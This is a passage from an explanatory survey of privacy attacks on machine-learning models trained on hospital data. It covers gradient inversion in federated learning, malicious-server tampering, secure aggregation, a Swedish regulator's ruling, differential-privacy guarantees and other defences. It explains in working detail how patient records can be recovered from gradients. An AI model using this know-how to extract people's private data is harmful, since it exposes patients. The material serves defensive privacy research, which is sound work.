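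Fu and colleagues connect the result to earlier work on a "privacy onion" effect, in which removing the most exposed records leaves others newly exposed. This may happen because a patient whose scan resembled a deleted one is now the only example of their kind. After each deletion, the hospital should therefore repeat its tests on the remaining patients and include attacks that use both versions of the model.

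## Checking what shared gradients reveal

A hospital with too few scans to train a good model alone can train one with other hospitals through federated learning, sending only gradients or parameter updates to a central server. But an update can expose a record more directly than a finished model does, because it may reflect only a few records, while the finished model combines the effects of thousands.

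### A round of federated learning

Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server sends the current parameters to the hospitals.
2. Each hospital computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of its own records.
3. Each hospital returns its gradient to the server.
4. The server averages the gradients, updates the parameters and starts the next round.

This version is called FedSGD. In the other common version, FedAvg, each hospital takes several training steps on its own data and returns the total change in the parameters.

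The scans never leave the hospital's machines. *SPEAR* (2024) notes that this fits better with privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR than pooling the data would. An update is a long list of numbers that doesn't obviously resemble a scan, but the server has the model that produced it and can try to work backwards to the records. This is called gradient inversion. An "honest-but-curious" server follows the procedure and only studies what it receives, while a dishonest one also tampers with the model it sends out.

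### One record, then two

In a fully connected layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results together and adds one more parameter, the bias. For a single record x, the gradients are:

gradient for the weights = c × x

gradient for the bias = c

Here c is the rate at which the loss changes as the neuron's total increases. If the record x is (2, −1, 3) and c is 0.5, the hospital sends a gradient of (1, −0.5, 1.5) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. The server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient and recovers the record exactly.

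In the previous section, an attacker used the same division to recover a patient's age and smoking status from a logistic regression model, but had to know every other training record. Here the hospital shares the gradient itself. The attack works even in the first round, before the model has memorised anything.

Suppose the batch also contains the record (4, 1, 1), with c = −0.25. It contributes (−1, −0.25, −0.25) for the weights and −0.25 for the bias. The server receives the average of the two records' gradients, but the halving cancels in the division, so we can work with the totals. These are (0, −0.75, 1.25) for the weights and 0.25 for the bias. Dividing gives (0, −3, 5), which is twice the first record minus the second. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) gives the general rule that the division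 returns a weighted sum of the records, with coefficients that add up to 1 but may be negative. The server does not know the coefficients, so it cannot easily separate the records.

A layer has many neurons, though. If they are ReLUs, a record activates a neuron and adds to its gradient only when the neuron's total input is positive. If only one record activates a neuron, that neuron's gradient still reveals the record exactly, however large the batch.

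### Searching for a record that gives the same gradient

Zhu and colleagues introduced a more general attack in 2019, which does not depend on this kind of layer. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, write its objective as:

minimise over x and y: d(∇L(x, y), g)

Here g is the gradient the server received, x and y are its guesses at the record and label, ∇L(x, y) is the gradient those guesses would produce, and d measures the distance between the two gradients. The server starts with random noise, computes the gradient that noise would produce, adjusts the pixels to bring that gradient closer to g, and repeats. Zhu and colleagues' public code attacked small, simple networks.

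In 2020, Geiping and colleagues changed the distance and added a preference for images that look natural:

minimise over x: 1 − cos(∇L(x, y), g) + λ × TV(x)

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises speckled images, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The search no longer includes the label because an attacker can usually work it out separately when the batch is small. These changes made reconstructions much better, including those of higher-resolution images from deeper networks.

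Text is harder to recover this way because an attacker can't gradually change one word into another. An attacker can instead adjust embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but this tends to recover the right tokens in the wrong order. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) presents Grab, an attack that alternates between adjusting the embeddings and reordering the resulting tokens. Grab recovered up to 92.9% of the text in benchmark tests on BERT-type models, which are mostly used to classify text.

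Earlier attacks on text had usually relied on settings that made the attack easier. Researchers had switched off dropout, which disables random units during training and so disturbs the gradient. They had also trained the embeddings, which leaks information by itself because only tokens in the batch have non-zero gradients in the embedding table. With dropout on and the embeddings frozen, Grab recovered up to 48.5 percentage points more text than the best earlier attack.

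### Recovering whole batches exactly

Gradient matching usually gives an approximation of the training records. Several newer attacks use the structure of the gradient, instead of searching for a match, to recover every record in a batch exactly.

*SPEAR* relies on the fact that every neuron in a fully connected layer receives the same batch. With 20 images and 1,000 neurons, the gradient has 1,000 rows, each a mixture of the same 20 images. Standard linear algebra finds 20 lists of numbers that generate all the rows, but these are also mixtures, and there are infinitely many ways to unmix them. ReLUs help the attacker find the right one. Before training, each image activates only about half of the neurons and contributes nothing to the other neurons' rows, so the correct unmixing has far more contributions of exactly zero than a wrong one.

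The attack repeatedly picks a random set of neurons, one fewer than the number of images in the batch. A set is useful if some image activates none of its neurons. For a batch of b images, the probability of this is about b / 2^(b−1), which is about 1 in 51 for 10 images, 1 in 670,000 for 25 and 1 in 11 trillion for 50. The attack recovered ImageNet batches of up to about 25 images in around a minute.

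Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack avoids this exponential computation. It first looks for records that are alone at some neuron. To tell a real record from a mixture, the server runs each candidate through its own copy of the model and checks whether the candidate would produce the bias gradients the server received. The server then subtracts the real records' contributions, which may leave other records alone at a neuron, and repeats the process. In the example above, suppose another neuron has already revealed (2, −1, 3). Subtracting that record's contribution leaves a weight gradient of (−1, −0.25, −0.25) and a bias gradient of −0.25. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the second record, (4, 1, 1).

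The table shows the average share of a batch they recovered when the server only observed:

| Records in the batch | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Smartphone sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 48.4% | 100% |
| 128 | 94.7% | 66.6% | 1.7% | 47.5% |
| 256 | 17.5% | 21.5% | 0.2% | 11.5% |

The attack recovers unusual records first, because they activate neurons that few other records activate. A large batch therefore protects typical patients better than patients with rare combinations of conditions. Models are also most likely to memorise the records of patients with these rare combinations.

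Language models have a limited vocabulary, so *DAGER* (2024) can test every token to see whether it was in the batch. The gradient of an attention layer, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, is built from the embeddings of the tokens in the batch. Suppose embeddings have three numbers and the batch contains only the tokens with embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Every column of the gradient then has a zero in third place, so a token whose embedding has a nonzero third number cannot have been in the batch. In models that read from left to right, the attack then joins the remaining tokens into passages one at a time, checking each extension against the gradient of the next attention layer.

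The test works only if the batch has fewer tokens than the embedding has numbers. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the hospital could expose eight letters of 500 tokens each in a single update. Larger models usually have longer embeddings, so they can leak more text at a time. *DAGER* reports almost perfect recovery of batches of up to 128 sequences from GPT-2, LLaMa-2 and BERT. It doesn't need the gradients of the embedding table, so freezing the embeddings does not stop the attack. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that deleting the smallest entries of the gradient also often fails to stop the latest attacks.

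### What a dishonest server can add

A server that only observes gradients relies on some records happening to be the only ones in the batch that activate a particular neuron. A dishonest server can make this happen by changing the weights and biases it sends out, which determine what activates each neuron. From a batch of 300 ImageNet images, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 11.9% by observing and 98% after changing the biases, without needing any sample data.

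Over several rounds, the server can also shift the threshold at which a neuron activates and compare the resulting gradients. If the shift activates the neuron for one more record, the change in the gradient comes from that record alone. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added a test that confirms when exactly one record lies between two thresholds. The test matters most for hospital tables. A failed reconstruction of a scan usually looks wrong, but a mixture of several rows can look like a plausible patient, so an attacker without the test cannot tell which rows are real. This difficulty had made tables seem safer than images. With the test, Diana and colleagues recovered exact rows from large batches.

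Valadi and colleagues cite research showing that participants can detect a server's tampering by inspecting the model or the gradients. Diana and colleagues assume that participants do not inspect either, so a hospital that does not trust the server should check each model before training it.

### Whether the attacks work on realistic models

Researchers disagree about how much of this threatens real systems. Valadi and colleagues tested gradient matching on modern image models under conditions that favoured the attacker. The server knew the label, the hospital took one training step, and in most tests its batch contained a single image.

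Of five modern classifiers trained on ImageNet, only Swin-T gave a partly recognisable image. Two others gave traces of colour, and the remaining two gave little but noise. When the batch had two images, Swin-T gave nothing recognisable either. Three object detectors also resisted reconstruction when updated in training mode.

Small design choices could decide whether the attack worked. In ResNet-18, an older classifier, it worked when the layers that rescale the network's internal values came before each convolution and failed when they came after. The second version also became vulnerable when the rescaling used fixed averages instead of averages from the current batch.

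Valadi and colleagues conclude that gradient matching is unlikely to recover images from modern, well-optimised models unless the attacker also has a model of what the images should look like. They say that two 2025 reviews for the USENIX Security conference, by Du and colleagues and by Carletti and colleagues, also found the attacks much more limited in realistic settings than early demonstrations implied. But Valadi and colleagues tried only one target image in each setting, and they warn that the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones they found vulnerable.

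Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack recovers over 94% of a batch of 128 images, but it needs a fully connected first layer followed by ReLUs, and the gradient from a single step. They tested it on a two-layer network with random initial parameters, so their results best describe the start of training. These results don't contradict those of Valadi and colleagues, who tested models that begin with layers that apply the same weights to many patches of an image. In those models, the gradient adds up all the patches, so dividing it does not return the image.

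Still, the conclusion of Valadi and colleagues covers only gradient matching. They left out exact attacks partly because these typically require the server to tamper with the model, but *SPEAR*, *DAGER* and the subtraction attack work without tampering. Gradient matching failed on Swin-T once a second image was added, whereas the exact attacks can separate dozens of records when the model has the right kind of layer.

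The hospital can act as the server and attack its own updates before sending any, but the attack has to suit the model. If the model feeds rows of patient data into a fully connected layer, the hospital should try dividing and subtracting gradients. For a language model, it should use an attack like *DAGER*, which also worked on updates from FedAvg. For a scan classifier that begins with convolutions, gradient matching is the obvious test, although a failure might mean only that the search got stuck.

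Valadi and colleagues offer a check for that case that needs less computation. Starting from random noise, the tester moves towards the true image in small steps and checks whether each step brings the gradients closer together than a random step of the same size would. In their experiments, full attacks always failed on models where random steps usually did better. Passing the check did not mean that an attack would succeed, and at ImageNet's usual resolution the check could not distinguish vulnerable models from resistant ones.

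### Hiding each hospital's update in a sum

The server needs only the sum of the hospitals' gradients, and secure aggregation lets it compute the sum without seeing the individual ones. In a common design, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its gradient and the other subtracts. Suppose the gradients for one parameter are 4, −1 and 6. Hospitals A and B share the number 50, A and C share 20, and B and C share 35:

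| Hospital | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 50 + 20 | 74 |
| B | −1 − 50 + 35 | −16 |
| C | 6 − 20 − 35 | −49 |

The random numbers cancel, so the numbers sent add up to 9, the same total as the true gradients. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so a masked number reveals nothing by itself.

Secure aggregation prevents the server from inverting one hospital's gradient, but the sum it receives is also the gradient of a larger batch. If three hospitals each use 40 records, the server receives the equivalent of a gradient for a batch of 120. With a suitable model and one step per round, the subtraction attack might still recover most of those records, although the server would not know which hospital each came from. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also note that secure aggregation alone does not prevent membership inference, so developers typically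 combine it with differential privacy. A dishonest server may be able to bypass secure aggregation entirely by sending different versions of the model to different participants, as Pasquini and colleagues showed in 2022.

Secure aggregation also doesn't limit what the finished model reveals to the people who receive it. If only two hospitals take part and both see the combined update, each can subtract its own contribution and recover the other's.

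### The Swedish heart-failure project

Two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They planned to train a shared model on details such as sex, age and length of stay. Each would train the model on its own patients' data and send the parameters to a central server, which would combine them and send the result back for further training. They tested the system without real patient data.

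Sweden's privacy authority, IMY, advised two healthcare providers in 2022 and explained its reasoning in *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023). IMY found that each provider appeared to have a legal basis for training on its own patients' data. The difficulty was whether sharing parameters would disclose patient data to the other provider, which could use the finished model and its own training data in an attack.

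IMY considered two attacks. With membership inference, one provider might learn that a patient with certain attributes was in the other's data and therefore had heart failure. With model inversion, it would start with an invented patient and adjust the details until the model predicted almost certain readmission, then infer that such a patient had probably been in the training data. The providers thought an attack would take specialist knowledge and a couple of weeks' work. IMY's *English Summary* calls obtaining the data "possible, albeit cumbersome", and concludes that the providers would be disclosing that data to each other. Patient data in Sweden is generally secret, and IMY did not assess whether any exception would allow the disclosure. It stressed that its conclusion did not apply to every form of federated learning.

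IMY gives no measured success rate for either attack. The inversion attack it describes is weak evidence of a leak, because a profile with a high predicted risk may only reflect what makes readmission likely for anyone, just as the link between genes and warfarin dose holds for patients in general. Membership inference is the more serious concern, though a few coarse details may fit many patients. But IMY was asking whether disclosure could be ruled out, and a few failed attacks would not have shown that it could.

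As a result, the project was not extended, according to Valadi and colleagues. They describe IMY's concern as gradient inversion, but both attacks in IMY's report use the finished shared model. Neither secure aggregation nor a model that resists gradient inversion would therefore have removed the risk IMY identified.

*Can the use of privacy enhancing technologies enable federated learning* later tested two technical remedies, differential privacy and fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server combine updates without decrypting them. It found the encryption promising, but encryption hides the updates only from the server, and each provider would still receive a usable model. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025) reports that combining differential privacy with secure aggregation gave a significantly better balance between privacy and usefulness.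 Valadi and colleagues say that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that each project has an adequate risk assessment.

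## What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the outcome of training, which limits the success of every attack, including those not yet invented. Failed attacks could not have settled IMY's question, because someone may later find a better attack.

### The definition

Let M be a training procedure, S a dataset that includes Mary's scan and S′ the same dataset without it. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set E of possible outputs,

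Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

and the same holds with S and S′ swapped. E could be, for example, all models whose loss on Mary's scan is below 1.2. If training without her scan produces such a model 10% of the time and ε is 1, training with it can do so at most about 27% of the time, plus δ. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, 7.4 at ε = 2 and 2,981 at ε = 8.

*Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) introduced this form of the definition under the name "δ-approximate ε-indistinguishability". The stricter version with δ = 0, now called pure differential privacy, appeared earlier that year in a paper whose journal version is *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016).

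The δ term allows for rare failures. Suppose a procedure gave each of 50,000 patients a 1 in 50,000 chance of having their scan published, and released nothing else. This would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/50,000, but still expose one patient on average. So δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

The probabilities come only from the randomness in training. The inequality must hold for every possible dataset, so it protects the most unusual patient as well as the average one. It also requires training to be random. If it weren't, an informed attacker could train once with Mary's scan and once without it, and see which result matched the released model.

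Differential privacy is a property of the procedure, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting a finished model's parameters. A guarantee must also specify its privacy unit, which is the data that S contains and S′ lacks, such as one scan or all of a patient's scans. Some versions of the definition replace one unit's data instead of removing it.

### Randomised response

According to the university slides *Lecture 2*, Warner proposed a survey method in 1965 that illustrates the definition. Suppose a hospital asks patients whether they have a stigmatised infection. Each patient secretly tosses a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth.

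An infected patient says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an uninfected one with probability 1/4. Changing a patient's true status therefore changes the probability of either answer by a factor of at most 3, so the survey is differentially private with ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and δ = 0. If 10% of patients are infected, someone who sees Mary answer "yes" can raise their estimate of the chance that she is infected from 10% to at most 25%.

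The hospital can still estimate how common the infection is. If a share p of patients is infected, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 3,000 of 10,000 patients say "yes", the estimate is p = 2 × (0.30 − 0.25) = 10%. The coin tosses give this estimate a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Quadrupling the number of patients would halve the error without changing each patient's protection.

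### The limit on membership inference

A membership attack flags Mary as a member if the released model falls in some set E. For instance, the attacker might flag her if LiRA's likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. For her scan, the TPR is the probability that this happens when the hospital trained on it, and the FPR is the probability when the hospital did not. Putting these into the definition gives

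TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The limit holds for any E the attacker chooses, even if the attacker can read the parameters, knows every other record and has unlimited computing power.

Applying the swapped inequality to the event that the attacker does not flag Mary gives a second limit, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ. If members and non-members are equally likely, the attacker's accuracy A is half the sum of TPR and 1 − FPR. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

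A ≤ (e^ε + δ) / (e^ε + 1)

The table shows both limits for pure differential privacy:

| ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest accuracy against a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 2, an attacker who wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand can identify at most about 7 members in a thousand, whereas LiRA identified 84 in a thousand on the undefended CIFAR-10 model. At ε = 8, the limit rules out almost nothing. Randomised response reaches the accuracy limit. At ε = ln 3 the limit is 75%, and someone who takes every answer at face value is right 75% of the time when "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be true.

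Under pure differential privacy, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that Mary was in the training data by at most e^ε. At ε = 2, an attacker who starts with a 1% probability that she was included can reach at most about 7%. Her likelihood ratio of 7.9 in the LiRA example could not occur at ε = 2, because e² is about 7.4.

### The trade-off curve

Attacks may succeed less often than the 99.97% limit allows, partly because ε and δ only summarise what the procedure guarantees. The full guarantee is a curve, which Dong, Roth and Su (2019) used to define f-differential privacy, or f-DP, in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*.

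For each false positive rate α, f(α) is a lower limit on the share of members that any attack must miss. A procedure is f-DP if every attack on every record satisfies

TPR ≤ 1 − f(FPR)

The pair (ε, δ) corresponds to one particular curve, made of straight lines:

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε × α, e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − α)}

Real procedures often have a curve that stays well above these lines almost everywhere. Suppose the hospital publishes the number of infected patients after adding noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Mary changes the count by at most 1. Even an attacker who knows everyone else's status has to tell a normal distribution centred on 0 from one centred on 1, using a single draw. Dong and colleagues call this Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 1, where μ is the distance between the centres in standard deviations. The curve is

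f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The same noisy count satisfies many (ε, δ) guarantees at once, including (1, 0.13), (2, 0.02) and (4.38, 0.00001). Developers usually quote one with a very small δ, but it gives much weaker limits than the curve:

| | From ε = 4.38, δ = 0.00001 | From the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 8.0% | 1.8% |
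| Highest accuracy against a coin toss | 98.8% | 69.1% |

The noise is the same in both columns. A reader who sees only "ε = 4.38" might conclude that the count gives almost no protection, even though the best possible attack is right only 69% of the time. SYNTHIA's *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, from a European project on synthetic health data, describes a case in which the usual conversion from ε suggested a 99% risk, but the curve showed a risk of at most 26%.

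The curve can also show that protection is poor. At μ = 3, an attacker can keep both error rates down to about 7%. Dong and colleagues consider this basically non-private, μ = 1 borderline, and μ = 0.5 reasonably private.

### What happens after release

Once the hospital has released a differentially private model, nothing anyone computes from it can weaken the guarantee, unless they use the training data again. This property is called post-processing. If someone applies a function g to the model, the result falls in a set E exactly when the model is in the set of models that g maps into E, and the definition already covers that set. If g is random, the argument holds for each outcome of its randomness, and so for the average.

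Users can therefore compress the model, fine-tune it on public data or query it without limit, and Mary's guarantee stays the same. Every attack is also post-processing. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) points out that the guarantee does not depend on what else an attacker knows, so a database published ten years later cannot undo it. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) presents a membership attack on image generators that identified up to three times as many members as earlier attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, but differential privacy remained an effective defence against it.

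If the hospital uses the same scans again, for example to fine-tune the model further, the post-processing guarantee no longer applies. Under a property called composition, the privacy losses then add up. Suppose the hospital trains two models on the same scans, each with ε = 1 and δ = 0. Including Mary's scan multiplies the probability of any outcome for the first model by at most e. Given that outcome, it also multiplies the probability of any outcome for the second model by at most e. The probability of the pair therefore grows by a factor of at most e², so the two models together have ε = 2. Dwork and colleagues proved in general that T releases that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are together (Tε, Tδ)-differentially private, even if each one depends on the results of those before it.

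Composition limits what an attacker can learn by comparing two versions of a model. The firm that published its exact mean salary before and after an employee left revealed that employee's pay, because neither figure had noise added. If the hospital trains both versions of its model with differential privacy, a patient whose scan is in both is still protected, with an ε equal to the sum of the two versions' ε values. If it removes Mary's scan and retrains from scratch, only the first version's ε applies to her, because the second run never used her scan.

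A training run is a composition of many noisy steps. For long runs, adding up the ε of every step gives a loose upper bound on the total. For instance, 10,000 steps with ε = 0.01 each add up to ε = 100. In practice, developers use calculations called privacy accountants, which give much smaller totals.

The trade-off curve explains part of the difference. If the hospital publishes its noisy count twice with fresh noise, an attacker can average the two counts, which shrinks the noise by a factor of √2. This raises μ from 1 to about 1.41 and the best possible accuracy from 69% to 76%. Adding the ε values gives ε = 8.76 with δ = 0.00002, whereas the curve for μ = 1.41 gives ε of about 6.3 for the same δ. Dong and colleagues showed that, in general, no single pair of ε and δ can describe a composition exactly. They also proved that, under suitable conditions, the curve for many small steps approaches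 a Gaussian one. However, curves are harder to work with than two numbers, and *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* (2025) describes composing them accurately as a challenge, especially when an algorithm combines its steps in complicated ways.

Group privacy is the guarantee that differential privacy gives for several records together, and it weakens as the number of records grows. Suppose the privacy unit is one scan, but Mary contributed ten. Removing each scan changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing all ten changes it by a factor of at most e^(10ε). With ε = 0.5, an attacker can tell whether one given scan was in the training data with at most 62% accuracy. For all ten together, ε is 5 and the limit rises to 99.3%.

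This limit is slightly too pessimistic. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, calculated the exact one for pure differential privacy, and for an even number k of records it gives

highest (TPR − FPR) = 1 − e^(−kε/2)

In Mary's case this is 0.918, which corresponds to an accuracy of 95.9%. Even with the correction, a guarantee for each scan gives weak protection to a patient like Mary who has many scans. To protect patients, the hospital should make each patient's whole set of scans the privacy unit.

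### Limits on reconstruction and extraction

Reconstruction is harder than membership inference, so a guarantee too weak to hide membership can still protect a record's contents. How well it protects them depends on how easily the attacker could have guessed them without the model.

Suppose the attacker knows every record but one and uses the model to guess the last. For each value that record could have, training on it makes the attacker at most e^ε times as likely to guess that value as training without it. A model trained without the record tells this attacker nothing new about it, so guesses based on such a model succeed no more often than the best blind guess. If κ is the success rate of the best blind guess, then under pure differential privacy

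success ≤ e^ε × κ

Balle and colleagues proved this along with a version for other forms of differential privacy. The table applies it to three secrets whose possible values are equally likely:

| What the attacker must guess | Blind guess | Limit at ε = 2 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 10 scans the hospital used | 10% | 74% | 99.97% |
| A four-digit PIN | 0.01% | 0.07% | 30% |
| A nine-digit number | 1 in a billion | 1 in 135 million | 1 in 335,000 |

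When e^ε × κ exceeds 100%, as it does for ten scans at ε = 8, the limit comes from the swapped form of the definition. So at ε = 8 the guarantee does almost nothing to hide which of ten scans the hospital used, but a nine-digit number is still very hard to recover.

In experiments on MNIST, Balle and colleagues found that even a large ε stopped their reconstructor network from recovering the missing digit, with negligible loss of model accuracy. At stronger privacy settings, the attack produced realistic but completely wrong digits.

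That attack used only the finished model. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) also gave the attacker every noisy gradient. DP-SGD, the standard way to train with differential privacy, limits the size of each record's gradient and adds noise to the sum. When the attacker had no list of candidate records, the attack began to work only at ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

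The attack is much stronger when the attacker has a shortlist of candidates. Hayes and colleagues argue that a shortlist also better reflects what attackers want, because someone studying a photograph of a car may care only about the four digits on its number plate, not every pixel. They derived a limit on the attacker's success rate directly from the steps of DP-SGD and built an attack that came close to it. With ten candidates, ε = 4 and 100 training steps, the limit was about 20% when each step used 1% of the records on average, and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. When each step used 99% of the records, the limit was about 35% and the attack succeeded about 32% of the time. The value of ε alone would give a limit of about 98%.

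Two models with the same ε can therefore differ in how well they resist reconstruction. A developer who cares only about reconstruction could accept a larger ε and add less noise. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a social network, where membership is public but private messages are not. A larger ε would be a poor choice for a hospital that needs to hide membership.

The trade-off curve gives one limit for several attacks. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, proved that

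success ≤ 1 − f(κ)

whether the attacker wants to single out a person's record, infer an attribute or reconstruct the whole record. They applied it to the state-level data from the 2020 US census, released with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Converting from ε and δ allowed an attacker's success rate to rise by more than 99 percentage points above a blind guess. An earlier, more careful method gave 73 points, and the curve gave 52. These figures are for whichever κ is worst. On a Gaussian curve with the same 52-point maximum, an attacker could guess a four-digit PIN at most about 1% of the time.

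More precise bounds on how often attacks can succeed let developers add less noise. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of text, limiting the success rate of reconstruction to at most 15 percentage points above that of a blind guess. Their calculation met this limit with less noise than the earlier method, raising accuracy from 52% to 70%.

They also warn that someone could make a release look safer by assuming an unrealistically low κ. An attacker who picks people at random might know only how common HIV is in the population, but one who targets a particular patient might know their age, neighbourhood and medical history. If the hospital cannot justify a particular κ, it can report the limit for the worst-case κ.

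For language models, Che and colleagues extended the limit to attackers who may prompt the model as often as they like, decode its predictions in any way and then submit a list of m guesses. Here κ is the chance that the best list of m blind guesses contains the secret. The number of prompts doesn't matter, because prompting is post-processing. If all N possible values of the secret are equally likely, pure differential privacy guarantees a success rate of at most τ (for τ up to 50%) when

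N ≥ e^ε × m / τ

At ε = 8, a secret needs about 300,000 possible values to keep the risk from a single guess below 1%. A random six-digit code has enough, but a four-digit PIN does not. If the attacker may submit 100 guesses, the secret needs about 30 million possible values. Che and colleagues proved that this threshold is exact, because for any smaller N, some differentially private procedure leaks the secret with a probability above τ. They designed that procedure to leak as much as the definition allows, so ordinary training may leak less.

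The blind guess uses everything the attacker knows, including the other training records. If Mary's letter lists drugs that doctors prescribe for only one disease, the diagnosis is easy to guess and the limit offers little protection. Repeated copies of the letter also weaken the limit. If there are five copies and the privacy unit is one copy, replacing ε with 5ε gives a safe limit.

Pure differential privacy also caps Feldman's memorisation score at (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1), which is about 0.46 at ε = 1. The photograph in the first section could not have scored 0.85 if ε had been below about 2.5. A training procedure with a small ε therefore cannot fit the lone, unusual records that Feldman argues an accurate model may need to memorise.

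A low memorisation score does not prove that a secret is safe. Che and colleagues built models from which an attacker could extract a text even though the usual loss-based scores showed no memorisation. They also built models that had measurably memorised a text but gave an attacker almost no chance of extracting it. They found the same mismatch in fine-tuned language models with billions of parameters. A hospital that relies on tests should therefore measure extraction as well as memorisation. A differential privacy guarantee limits both, but how tightly depends on ε and on the attacker's chance of guessing the secret without the model.

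### What the guarantee does not cover

Differential privacy does not keep facts about the population secret. An insurer could still raise a smoker's premiums after learning from a differentially private model that smokers have a higher risk of cancer, and a model that predicts warfarin doses could still help someone guess a patient's genes.

Differential privacy does not hide properties of the whole dataset either, such as the share of smokers. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether 30% or 32% of 50,000 patients smoke, a difference of 1,000 records. Even with ε = 0.1 for each patient, group privacy gives ε = 100 for 1,000 records together, which is no protection. A hospital that must keep such figures secret needs another defence.

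A fact about one person can also appear in many records. Mary's diagnosis might be in her own notes, her husband's notes and a letter about her daughter's genetic test. If the privacy unit is one patient's file, the guarantee covers only what her own file adds, and the model may still learn the diagnosis from the other two. Kulynych and colleagues note that this problem is hard to avoid with web text, because developers often cannot find every document that mentions a person. They may have to make each document the privacy unit, and the guarantee then limits the risk from a single document, not the total risk to the person.

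## Why differential privacy was preferred to other defences

Most other defences need less computation than differential privacy and reduce accuracy less. But researchers designed many of them to stop a particular attack, and other researchers then bypassed them by changing the attack.

### Removing names and repeated records

A hospital would normally start by deleting names, addresses and patient numbers, but the remaining details can still identify people. In 1997, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, in state employees' health data with the names removed. She matched his postcode, date of birth and sex to a list of voters in the city where he lived.

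Deleting names does not stop an attacker who already has Mary's scan from finding out whether the hospital trained on it. It helps more against extraction, because a language model cannot reveal a name that its training data never contained. But software that searches free text for names misses some, and a letter that mentions a rare disease, a village and an occupation may identify a patient without naming anyone.

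Deduplication deletes repeated passages, which are the ones language models memorise most. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about a tenth as often. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

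Deduplication takes little computation and tends not to harm the model, so it is worth doing alongside any other defence. But it does not protect a patient whose letter occurs only once, and fine-tuning can make a model memorise such letters. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that deduplication can also undermine differential privacy. If the hospital deletes near-duplicates before training, including Mary's scan may cause it to delete several similar scans. Her data then changes many records in the training set, but the guarantee for the training step covers a change to only one.

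### Reducing overfitting

Overfitting makes membership inference easier, so many defences are standard remedies for overfitting, such as early stopping, L2 regularisation and dropout. In 2018, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr introduced adversarial regularisation, which trains the model together with a simulated attacker and penalises the model whenever the attacker identifies a training record.

*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) proposed early stopping as the minimum standard for such defences. Training for fewer passes also gives up a little accuracy for privacy, so a more complicated method should do better. According to *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021), which reviews this work, adversarial regularisation did not do better than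 early stopping.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) compared defences on models trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. Its simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model classifies it correctly. This attack was still at least 60% accurate against most forms of regularisation. Only very strong L2 regularisation and differential privacy consistently reduced the leak, including for unusual images, but both made the model much less accurate.

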